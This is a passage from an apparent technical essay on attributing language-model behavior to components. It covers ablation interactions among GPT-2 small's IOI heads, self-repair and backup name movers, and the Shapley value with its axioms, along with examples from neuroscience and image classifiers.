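where everything else works normally. We subtract the interaction because each separate loss already includes it. The synergistic system gives 9 + 6 − 5 = 10 and the redundant one gives 4 + 1 + 5 = 10. For larger sets, we add the three-way interactions, subtract the four-way ones and so on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define their pairwise term with the opposite sign, so it is negative for synergistic pairs.

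Even a pairwise interaction depends on the state of the other components. Aghilar and colleagues analyze a task with three random bits, in which the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. Accuracy is 100 percent if all three bits are intact and 50 percent if any of them is replaced with another random bit. When no bits are intact at the start, restoring one gains nothing and every pairwise interaction is 0, so the three-way interaction accounts for the whole improvement. When all three are intact at the start, replacing one loses 50 points, and each pair has an interaction of 100 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 50 points. The total loss is the sum of the individual losses, minus the pairwise interactions, plus the three-way interaction, or 150 − 150 + 50 = 50 points.

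Aghilar and colleagues found a similar dependence among the ten IOI heads. For each pair of heads, they calculated the interaction in all 256 states of the other eight heads and recorded the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy. The table gives averages over the pairs with each combination of roles.

| Roles | Strongest synergy | Strongest redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
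| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

The first three rows fit the known circuit, in which S-inhibition heads depend on the signal from duplicate-token and induction heads, and those two groups provide much the same signal by different routes. The name movers are harder to classify because whether they show synergy or redundancy depends on the state of the other heads.

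Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found synergy in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head. For the Greater-Than task, earlier researchers had described the first MLP layers of GPT-2 small mainly as a chain, in which each layer relies on the ones before it. A chain should produce synergy, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues did find positive interactions between MLP 0 and MLPs 1, 2 and 3, of 0.29, 0.39 and 0.36. But MLP 2 had negative interactions with MLP 1 (−0.22) and MLP 3 (−0.13), so it partly duplicates their work. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum.

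### Ablating more heads can do less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated whole groups of heads on the IOI task. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads caused the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompts.

Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit works and raises it by 1.08 when it doesn't, so their interaction with the circuit is 2.52. The circuit's share of the total effect, 3.68, depends on the same interaction. Restoring the circuit alone recovers 2.24, or 61 percent of the total, but removing it lowers the score by 4.75, or 129 percent.

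Erramilli studied the interactions between groups within the circuit. Ablating the three name movers lowered the score by 0.304 on average, and ablating the two negative name movers raised it by 2.270. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would raise the score by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136, so the interaction is −1.83. The negative heads suppress the name that the name movers copy, and without the name movers they have little to suppress. The sign of an interaction therefore doesn't identify the mechanism behind it, since a negative interaction usually suggests that two components can replace each other, and these groups do opposite things.

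Erramilli then tested how well an additive model predicts the effects of new combinations of ablations, using 239 combinations of name movers, backup heads and negative name movers. A model that added up a separate effect for each group explained 75 percent of the variation in the score. Including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised this to 89 percent, and including all three pairwise interactions raised it to 91 percent. The 75 percent depends on the mix of combinations tested, and Erramilli deliberately included many with at least two ablated name movers because backup heads matter most in those cases.

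Strong interactions don't seem to occur everywhere. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the effect of ablating a random set of heads together was roughly the sum of their separate effects, which was not the case for name movers and their backups. In an experiment on refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli's additive model explained 98 percent of the variation after a simple correction for scale, and adding pairwise interactions did not improve its predictions.

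### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify connections by how the receiving component combines its inputs. The receiver needs all of its inputs in an AND gate and any one of them in an OR gate, while in an ADDER gate each input adds its own effect. Chen and colleagues built each type in a tiny transformer with two heads. Let x be the sum of the heads' outputs, and let ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

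| Gate | Receiver's output | Neither head works | One works | Both work | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

A working head outputs 1, except that one of the ADDER gate's heads outputs 1.5.

As with the gates in the first section, removing one connection at a time misses the inputs to an OR gate, and restoring one at a time misses the inputs to an AND gate. Either approach finds the inputs to an ADDER gate. Some search methods find one of an OR gate's two inputs because they leave each discarded connection ablated. Removing the first input doesn't change the output, so the method discards it. The second input then becomes essential, so the method keeps it. The search order determines which input is kept. Fast gradient methods miss both inputs because they estimate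 the effect of each connection with all the others intact.

Chen and colleagues therefore searched for circuits both by removing connections and by restoring them. They classified a connection as AND if they found it only by removal, as OR if they found it only by restoration, and as ADDER if they found it both ways. To test these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they removed either one or two connections into the same receiver. Removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, little damage for OR gates, and much less damage than removing two for ADDER gates. In the IOI circuit, AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, while OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function.

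Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates contributed more to the output than either of the other types, on three tasks and with three methods for finding circuits. This is evidence that these circuits are partly additive, since much of their effect passes through connections that matter in both directions. However, an ADDER label doesn't establish that the effects in the two directions are equal. In the synergistic system, A has a gain of 40 percent and a loss of 90 percent, and B has a gain of 10 percent and a loss of 60 percent. With a cutoff of 30 percent in both directions, A would count as ADDER and B as AND, although both are part of the same interaction.

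The proportions of the three types are an even weaker measure of how additive a model is, because they depend on the discovery method. A greedy search that keeps every connection above a cutoff found nearly equal numbers of each, while a method that optimizes the whole circuit at once found mostly ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues explain that the second method tends to discard the inputs to an AND gate because the gate's effect is divided between them, which makes each input look less valuable.

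Circuit size also affects the classification. If the circuit found by removal is much larger than the one found by restoration, it will contain many additive connections that the smaller circuit omits, and these will be misclassified as AND. Chen and colleagues used circuits of equal size to limit this problem.

### How the scale affects interactions

Wahlsten's point that causes may interact on one scale and add up exactly on another also applies to components. For example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.1 with neither component, 0.2 with A, 0.4 with B and 0.8 with both.

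| | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| A | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.41 |
| Both | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| Interaction | 0.3 | 0 | 0.98 |

A always doubles the probability of the answer and B always quadruples it, so their effects on log-probability add exactly and the interaction is zero. But if the baseline probability is 0.1, the interaction is 0.3 in probability and 0.98 in log-odds, which equal the logit difference when there are only two possible answers.

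The sign of the interaction can also depend on the starting logit difference. Suppose two components, A and B, each add 2 to the logit difference between two answers, whatever the other does. If the difference starts at −4, either component alone raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, and both together raise it to 0.50. The interaction measured in probabilities is 0.28, so the components look synergistic. If the difference starts at 0, either component alone raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and both together raise it to 0.98. The interaction is then −0.28, so the same components look redundant.

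Heimersheim and Nanda find that most patching effects are roughly additive in logit differences, though they acknowledge exceptions. They warn against using accuracy to explore a model, because it can make two additive components look like an AND gate. This happens when the answer becomes correct only above a threshold logit difference that the components reach together but not alone.

The removal tests by Chen and colleagues instead used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in logits. If a model gives two answers equal probability, changing the logit difference by 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.005, and changing it by 0.4 gives 0.020. Removing two additive connections can therefore produce four times the divergence of removing one, which would look like redundancy.

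Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem. In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss a study of lung cancer and exposure to smoking and asbestos. Compared with people exposed to neither, the risk was 21.7 times as high for people who only smoked, 10.2 times as high for people exposed only to asbestos, and 43.1 times as high for people exposed to both. The combined figure would be 30.9 if the extra risks added up and 221.3 if the risks multiplied. The interaction is therefore positive on the risk scale, though not statistically significant, and negative on the logarithmic scale. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, and the risk scale is more useful for that purpose because it shows how many cases would be prevented.

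### Interactions that no rescaling can remove

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. A transformation that preserves the order of the scores can't remove a reversal. If A raises the score without B but lowers it with B, it does so on every such scale, so A's two effects can't be equal. Such a transformation also can't remove the interaction in a perfect AND or OR gate, because each component has an effect in only one state of the other, and this remains true after rescaling.

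Some of the IOI interactions are reversals of this kind. Head 6 in layer 9 raises the average score when restored in a corrupted run but lowers it when working in a clean run. The heads outside the circuit also raise or lower the score depending on whether the circuit works. No order-preserving transformation of these average scores would make the effects additive. But Berrington de González and Cox caution against treating reversals as the only real interactions, since removable ones can also be important. They add that a transformation is a poor choice if nobody can interpret the new scale.

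Even when a transformation removes an interaction, it may not determine the components' shares. The synergistic system scores 0 with neither component, 1 with B, 4 with A and 10 with both. We could relabel these scores as 0, 1, 4 and 5, which preserves their order and makes the effects additive. A then contributes 4 of the 5 points, or 80 percent. Relabeling them as 0, 2, 3 and 5 also preserves the order and makes the effects additive, but gives A 60 percent. Other additive scales would give A any share between 50 and 100 percent, so we would need a separate reason to prefer one of them.

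## Backup components and the effects that single ablations miss

In a variant of Sober's example of a particle under two forces, a cause contributes more than the difference it makes. Gravity accelerates the particle by 6 m/s², and an electrical force adds 4 m/s². A third force would add 3 m/s², but only if the electrical force were absent. The particle accelerates at 10 m/s², and the electrical force contributes 4 m/s² of that, because the third force is inactive. But removing the electrical force would lower the acceleration only to 9 m/s², a difference of 1 m/s². If the third force supplied 4 m/s² instead, removing the electrical force would not change the acceleration.

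Ablating a transformer component may cause later components to change their outputs in a way that partly restores the behavior, which researchers call self-repair. The measured effect of the ablation then understates what the component contributed in the intact model.

### Backup name movers and completeness

The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit are an early example. Wang and colleagues documented eight, all in the model's last three layers.

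A faithfulness test gives researchers little reason to include backup heads in a circuit, because the intact model barely relies on them. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires a circuit to react to the loss of its own heads as the full model does. For a circuit C and any set K of its heads, v(C without K) should be close to v(all except K). Suppose the full model scores 4, or 3.6 after a researcher ablates the name movers. A circuit without backup heads might also score 4, which would make it perfectly faithful, but it would be badly incomplete if its score fell to 0 without the name movers.

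### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. The fall should be at least as large as the contribution, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

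Later layers reacted in two ways. In some examples, an attention layer after the ablated one contributed more to the answer than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, the two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly contributes 2 logits would lower the answer's logit by only 0.6.

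These reactions imply different shares for the ablated layer. If late MLP layers were erasing 1.4 of its 2 logits, the ablated layer's net contribution was already 0.6, and the ablation measured it correctly. If another attention layer instead wrote 1.4 logits only after the ablation, the ablated layer had supplied all 2 logits in the intact model. The direct contribution and the loss on removal are the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine how the later layers changed to distinguish them. McGrath and colleagues found that attention layers contributed more to the response after ablating early layers. After they ablated layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less.

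Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout. They conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks a component and so favors networks that can tolerate the failure.

### How complete self-repair is

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text from the data used to train language models. They define self-repair as

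change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The measurements for each head used the 2 percent of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but on average it rarely made up for a head's whole contribution. Self-repair also varied greatly between tokens for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

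Part of this repair requires no other head or MLP layer to change its output. When a head stops writing, the standard deviation of the residual stream usually falls, so the final normalization step amplifies everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no later component changes its output, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution.

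Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation removes this contribution. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2 percent change in the divisor offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. Because the raw figures include extreme values, they limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. They therefore treat the estimate as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise measurement.

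They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons that erase part of what a head writes and erase less when the head is ablated. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10 percent of the head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved varied by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating for a particular head on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

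Rushing and Nanda think repair does limited damage to circuit discovery because it is incomplete. A few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation can still identify them when repair hides much of the drop in performance. This is little help to someone who wants to report a component's percentage of responsibility, which depends on the size of the drop.

### Ablating name movers and backups together

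*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the discrepancy for the name movers in GPT-2 small. Replacing the outputs of the three name movers with zeros lowered the average logit difference on the paper's IOI prompts by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, but the direct contributions changed much more.

| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
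| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' share of the behavior is therefore 98 percent when measured by direct contribution and 11 percent when measured by how much of the behavior is lost when they are removed. The table also shows that the documented backups account for only about half of the compensation. The rest comes from the other 133 heads, whose combined contribution rises from negative to positive. Part of this rise probably comes from the negative name movers, which have less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

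Ablating the backups as well reveals how much the model depends on having one group or the other.

| Heads ablated | Sum of the losses from ablating each head separately | Loss from ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The interaction between the two groups is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72, which indicates strong redundancy. Ablating the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 when the name movers are intact and by 1.02 when they are also ablated. The model keeps about half of its original logit difference even with all 11 heads ablated, so the list of documented backups may be incomplete. Heads 1 and 6 in layer 11 also behave like backups.

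To check that the backups' response matters, the researchers ablated the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

The backups also respond to partial ablation. When the researchers reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of 25 percent, the backups' outputs grew at each step and were 15 percent larger at full ablation.

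### What the intact model does not reveal

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that some measurements of the intact model can't distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A simplified version of the proof uses two heads whose outputs, b and n, are 1 when the heads work and 0 when a researcher ablates them. Let q be 1 when the name movers work and 0 when they don't, and let

score = q + (1 − q) × b.

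The output n doesn't appear in the formula, so its head is irrelevant. The head that outputs b is a backup, because b affects the score only if q is 0. In the intact model, both heads output 1, and ablating either one or slightly changing its output leaves the score at 1. A method that rates each head by its output, its gradient (the effect of a small change in its output) and how much the score drops when it is removed must therefore rate the two equally. But once the name movers are removed, the score equals b, so ablating the backup lowers the score from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

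The paper's own method, also called conditional co-ablation, compares these two situations. The score for a head is

size of its ablation effect without the name movers − size of its ablation effect with them.

The size of an ablation's effect is the variance of the logit changes it causes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over prompts. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Each head's effect in the intact model is subtracted, so a head that matters equally with and without the name movers scores 0. Because the method ablates all three name movers together, the change in a head's effect includes its interactions with every combination of them, not only with each one individually.

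For GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Ranking heads by the effect of a single ablation did so 60 percent of the time, and the best gradient method applied to the intact model did so 67 percent of the time. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 76 percent. The result depends on which heads are removed, since the figure averaged 40 percent when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage.

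A ranking that is good overall can still miss some backups. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads. Adding those top eight to a circuit without backups still made it more complete. Before the addition, the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the top eight reduced this difference to 0.24, whereas adding random heads instead gave a difference of 0.50. The evidence from other groups of heads is weaker. Across twelve tests that included S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads, the average rank correlation between the scores and each head's amount of repair was only 0.12, although the correlation was positive in eleven of them.

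The proof applies only to methods that examine heads one at a time, and it assumes a perfectly dormant backup. In the intact model, the size of a real backup's output tends to vary with the size of the name movers' outputs. Ranking heads by this correlation was 93 percent accurate, almost as accurate as conditional co-ablation. Backups also attend to the indirect object much more than most heads do. A researcher who already knows what name movers do can therefore find likely backups without ablating anything, but needs an ablation to learn how much the behavior depends on them.

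### Hidden redundancy in other behaviors

Single ablations can also miss most of the mechanism behind induction, in which a model copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) tested this by giving models a block of random tokens twice and measuring how much better they predicted the second copy. Wang had sorted the heads of GPT-2 small into groups using only the model's weights. One group of 30 heads contained all five that earlier methods identify as induction heads. Ablating parts of this group removed the following percentages of the improvement.

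| Heads ablated | Improvement lost |
|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% |
| 1 previous-token head | 1.9% |
| 24 remaining heads | 13.5% |
| Previous-token head and 24 remaining heads | 72.9% |
| All 30 | 94.7% |

Ablating the previous-token head and the 24 remaining heads separately causes losses that add up to 15.4 percent, but ablating them together causes a loss of 72.9 percent. This suggests that some of the 24 can perform the previous-token head's function. The pattern is reversed for the five induction heads and the other 25, whose separate losses add up to 133.7 percent and whose joint loss is 94.7 percent. This excess is a sign of synergy, not of overlap as Wang describes it, so the induction heads and the other 25 probably depend on each other.

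In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7 percent of the improvement, while ablating all 47 heads in their group removed 93.4 percent. Ablating random sets of 47 heads from outside the group removed about 2 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with Rushing and Nanda's informal observation that induction heads don't seem to be subject to self-repair. But Wang did not measure whether the remaining heads changed their outputs after the ablation. They may have been copying tokens all along, in which case they were redundant but not dormant.

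In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the losses from ablating random sets of heads were additive, which suggests that redundancy is concentrated among heads with related functions. Some behaviors may also lack a complete backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models choose between animate and inanimate nouns. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". They looked for the smallest circuit that restored at least 85 percent of the difference between such prompts. The circuit contained 1.74 percent of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13 percent in the other three models, and depended mostly on MLP layers spread over much of the network.

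Punzo and colleagues report that these circuits are both necessary and sufficient for the behavior. If so, the connections outside them can't fully take over, although the circuits are large enough to contain some backups of their own.

### Whether a dormant backup deserves a share

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the components that compensate after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda raise the same problem for a head that makes a large direct contribution even though removing it doesn't hurt performance. Such a head could be "irrelevant or important yet compensated for".

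One answer is that a dormant backup deserves no share. Sober's third force contributes nothing to the particle's actual acceleration, however strong it would have been. Similarly, in the formula above, the name movers produce the whole score of 1 in the intact model, and the backup adds (1 − 1) × 1 = 0. Removing either one alone does not lower the score, so the loss on removal assigns none of the score to either. Someone who accepts this answer would see that as a defect of the measure, not a reason to credit the backup.

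McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality could help, because it lets us hold parts of a system at their actual values while changing a suspected cause. If we hold the backup's contribution at its actual value of 0 and ablate the name movers, the score falls from 1 to 0, so the name movers count as a cause. Ablating the backup while the name movers work changes nothing, so the backup does not count as a cause.

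This test can identify a cause without determining its share, because the size of the effect depends on what we hold fixed. In GPT-2 small, the effect of ablating the name movers is 0.28 if every other component can respond. It is about 0.85 if we freeze the eight backups at their original outputs, and 2.52 if we count only the name movers' direct contribution, which excludes all responses by other components.

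Maxwell and Sober (2025), in *Comparing the Strengths of Two Causes of an Effect*, propose a "zeroing-out" criterion for judging whether smoking or asbestos had the stronger influence on one person's lung cancer. In their case, neither cause caused the other. Name movers and backups don't satisfy this condition, because removing the name movers changes what the backups write.

The other answer is that backups deserve a share of responsibility because a claim about a circuit usually covers more than one run. Someone who wants to remove a behavior from a model has to disable the backups too, and an account that gave them no role would be misleading. Completeness has the same rationale, since leaving backups out of a circuit leads to wrong predictions about what the model does when its name movers fail.

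Whether a head is a backup also depends on the prompts. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text the backup name movers sometimes copy names themselves. Over a broad enough set of prompts, they would therefore receive a share of responsibility even under the stricter standard. They are also partly active on the IOI prompts, where they directly contribute 0.57, or 22 percent of the intact model's logit difference.

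If we give a dormant backup a share, its size depends on how often we assume the name movers fail. In the formula, the backup makes an average difference of 0 if they never fail, 0.1 if they fail a tenth of the time, and 0.5 if they fail half the time. Lewontin objected to this dependence on frequencies in the analysis of variance. The Shapley value fixes the frequencies by averaging over every order in which the components could be added, and gives the name movers and the backup half the score each.

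## How the Shapley value divides an effect among components

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this rule in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players can earn more together than apart. Such a game consists of a list of players and a number v(S) for every set S of players, which is what those players can earn without the others. We can treat a network's components as players and define v(S) as the network's behavior score when only the components in S work.

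Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes players arriving one at a time, with all orders equally likely. A player's value is the average amount they add on arrival. In the synergistic system from the first section, A adds 4 points if it arrives first and 9 if it arrives second, so its value is (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5. B adds 1 or 6, so its value is (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the gain on restoration and the loss on removal, and it splits the 5 points of synergy equally.

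One of Shapley's examples is a market for gloves in which one player owns a left glove and two players each own a right glove. A pair sells for $1, and a single glove is worthless. The table shows how much value each player adds in each of the six orders in which they could join.

| Order of arrival | Left | Right 1 | Right 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right 1, right 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left, right 2, right 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
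| Right 1, left, right 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 1, right 2, left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 2, left, right 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 2, right 1, left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A transformer has the same structure as the glove market if one head supplies a signal and either of two copying heads can use it. If each head's credit is the loss from removing it, the signal head gets the whole score and the copying heads get none. If credit is the gain from restoring a head alone, all three get none. The Shapley shares add up to the whole score and give credit both to the signal head, which the others need, and to the copying heads, which can replace each other. Shapley makes a similar comparison with competitive prices, under which the gloves in oversupply would be worth nothing.

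Averaging over all orders gives interchangeable copying heads equal shares. A single fixed order would also produce shares that add up to the total, but if the signal head came first, the copying head added next would get the whole score and the last one would get nothing. A dormant backup receives credit because in some orders it is added before the component it would replace.

### The formula

There are n! orders of n components, but what a component i adds depends only on which components arrived before it. We can therefore group the orders by that earlier set, S:

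The Shapley value of component i is the average change in the effect when i is added to the components already present, taken over every order in which the n components could be added. It equals the sum, over all sets S of components that exclude i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ], where |S| is the number of components in S and v(S) is the effect when only those components are present.

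Here |S| is the number of components in S. The first factorial counts the ways to order the components before i, and the second counts the ways to order those after it. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, as *Compositional RL* (2026) explains when it applies the formula to teams of language models. The first right glove adds value only when S contains just the left glove, and the weight of that set is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

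The weights of all sets of a given size add up to 1/n, so every number of other working components, from 0 to n − 1, counts equally. In a system of two components, the gain from restoring a component alone and the loss from removing it alone each make up half of the average. For a head in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the gain and the loss each have a weight of 1/144, and the rest of the weight goes to models in which some of the other heads work and some don't.

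### Four axioms

The case for this particular average rests on four axioms, or requirements that a rule for dividing the score should meet. Each excludes a rule that might otherwise seem reasonable.

| Axiom | Requirement | A rule that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to v(all) − v(none) | Loss on removal |
| Symmetry | Two components that add the same amount to every set of the others get equal shares | Crediting components in one fixed order |
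| Dummy | A component that adds nothing to any set gets 0 | Equal shares for all components |
| Additivity | If a score is the sum of two scores, a component's share of it is the sum of its shares of the two | Losses on removal, rescaled to add up to the total |

Symmetry requires that two heads get equal shares if exchanging one for the other never changes the score v, even if the heads are in different layers and work by different mechanisms.

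The dummy axiom applies to a head only if removing it has no effect on the intact model or on any partly ablated model. In the formula from the previous section, score = q + (1 − q) × b, the axiom applies to the irrelevant head but not to the backup, because the backup adds 1 to the score whenever it arrives before the name movers. The Shapley value therefore distinguishes the two heads, even though removing either one alone from the intact model has no effect.

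When researchers combine scores, additivity requires that a component's share of an average over prompts equal the average of its shares on the individual prompts, and that its share of a logit difference equal its share of the correct answer's logit minus its share of the wrong answer's. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, give the example of a medical model used at several hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patients' data. Each hospital can calculate the shares on its own data, and the researchers can then add them up.

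Rescaled losses fail this test. Suppose the synergistic system describes one prompt, and on another prompt A adds nothing and B adds 10. The losses on the first prompt are 9 and 6, so rescaling them to a total of 10 gives A 6 points. A gets 0 on the second prompt, so its shares sum to 6. But if we add the two prompts' scores before rescaling, the losses are 9 and 16 and the total is 20, so A gets 20 × 9/25 = 7.2 points.

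### The uniqueness theorem

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. The proof starts by splitting the score into pieces, one for each set of components. Each piece adds a fixed amount to the score if every component in its set works, and nothing otherwise. For the synergistic system, the pieces are 4 for A, 1 for B, and 5 for A and B together, which is their interaction.

The axioms then determine how to divide each piece. Components outside the set are dummies and get 0. Those inside it are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency these shares add up to the whole piece. By additivity, each component's total is the sum of its shares of all the pieces, so A gets 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and B gets 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. In the glove market, the left glove and either right glove together have a piece of 1, and all three gloves together have a piece of −1 because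 the second right glove adds no value. The left glove therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, as before.

The strongest argument for the Shapley value is that its axioms allow only one way to divide the effect, so anyone who wants different shares has to give up at least one axiom.

Additivity is probably the easiest axiom to doubt, since it concerns bookkeeping more than fairness. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) derives the same rule without it, keeping efficiency and symmetry but replacing the other two axioms with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that a player's share not fall if the game changes so that the player adds at least as much as before to every set. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property. Monotonicity is useful for comparing a network at two stages of training, because a component that has become more useful in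 every combination should not appear to have lost importance.

A researcher who has only one network to explain does not need to apply the axioms to every conceivable game. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms still uniquely determine the Shapley value when applied only to one game, its subgames, and the games that result from adding and subtracting them. For a network, a subgame is the same network with some components permanently ablated.

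### From brain lesions to image filters

Neuroscientists needed such a rule before interpretability researchers did. They often infer a brain region's function from what an animal or patient can no longer do after losing that region. *Causal localization of neural function* points out that most such studies damage one element at a time, which reveals little about elements that interact. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, therefore proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates each element's contribution from experiments that disable several elements at once. They tested it on a computer model of a neural system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a brain.

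Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to a much larger artificial network, the image classifier Inception-v3. They treated its 17,216 filters as the components, each of which detects one visual pattern anywhere in the image. They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, and used the classifier's accuracy as v(S).

Most filters had Shapley values close to 0. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for recognizing one kind of object, such as a zebra. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing those that caused the largest losses when removed individually.

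Negative values were also useful. A second network, with 2,976 filters, labeled faces as male or female, and it classified only 54.7 percent of black women correctly. Ghorbani and Zou calculated each filter's share of the accuracy on a test set balanced by race and gender, then removed the filters with the most negative shares. Accuracy for black women rose to 81.9 percent, and average accuracy rose from 84.9 to 91.7 percent.

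These experiments show that Shapley values are good at selecting filters to remove. They are weaker evidence about the size of any one filter's share, because removing the top ten filters tests their joint effect in an otherwise intact network, and the ten shares need not add up to that effect.

### Attention heads

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used the method to study why multilingual models get worse at each language as they learn more. Their model, XLM-R, has 144 attention heads. They trained it further on English examples, then tested in 15 languages whether it could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They defined v(S) as the accuracy with only the heads in S working minus the accuracy with none working, so that v(none) is 0.

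The values correlated strongly between all the languages except Swahili. One head in the sixth layer had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. Held and Yang then removed the four to nine heads with negative values for each language, without further training. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, though not all the gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was in Chinese, from 73.5 to 77.2 percent.

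Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, calculated Shapley values for the 144 attention heads in each of two older English models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 67 grammatical constructions. They used the resulting 144 numbers per construction to sort the constructions into ten groups. Related constructions often fell into the same group, for example several rules about which parts of a sentence a question can be about. This grouping depends less on whether a head's share is 3 or 4 percent than on whether the same heads have high shares for similar constructions.

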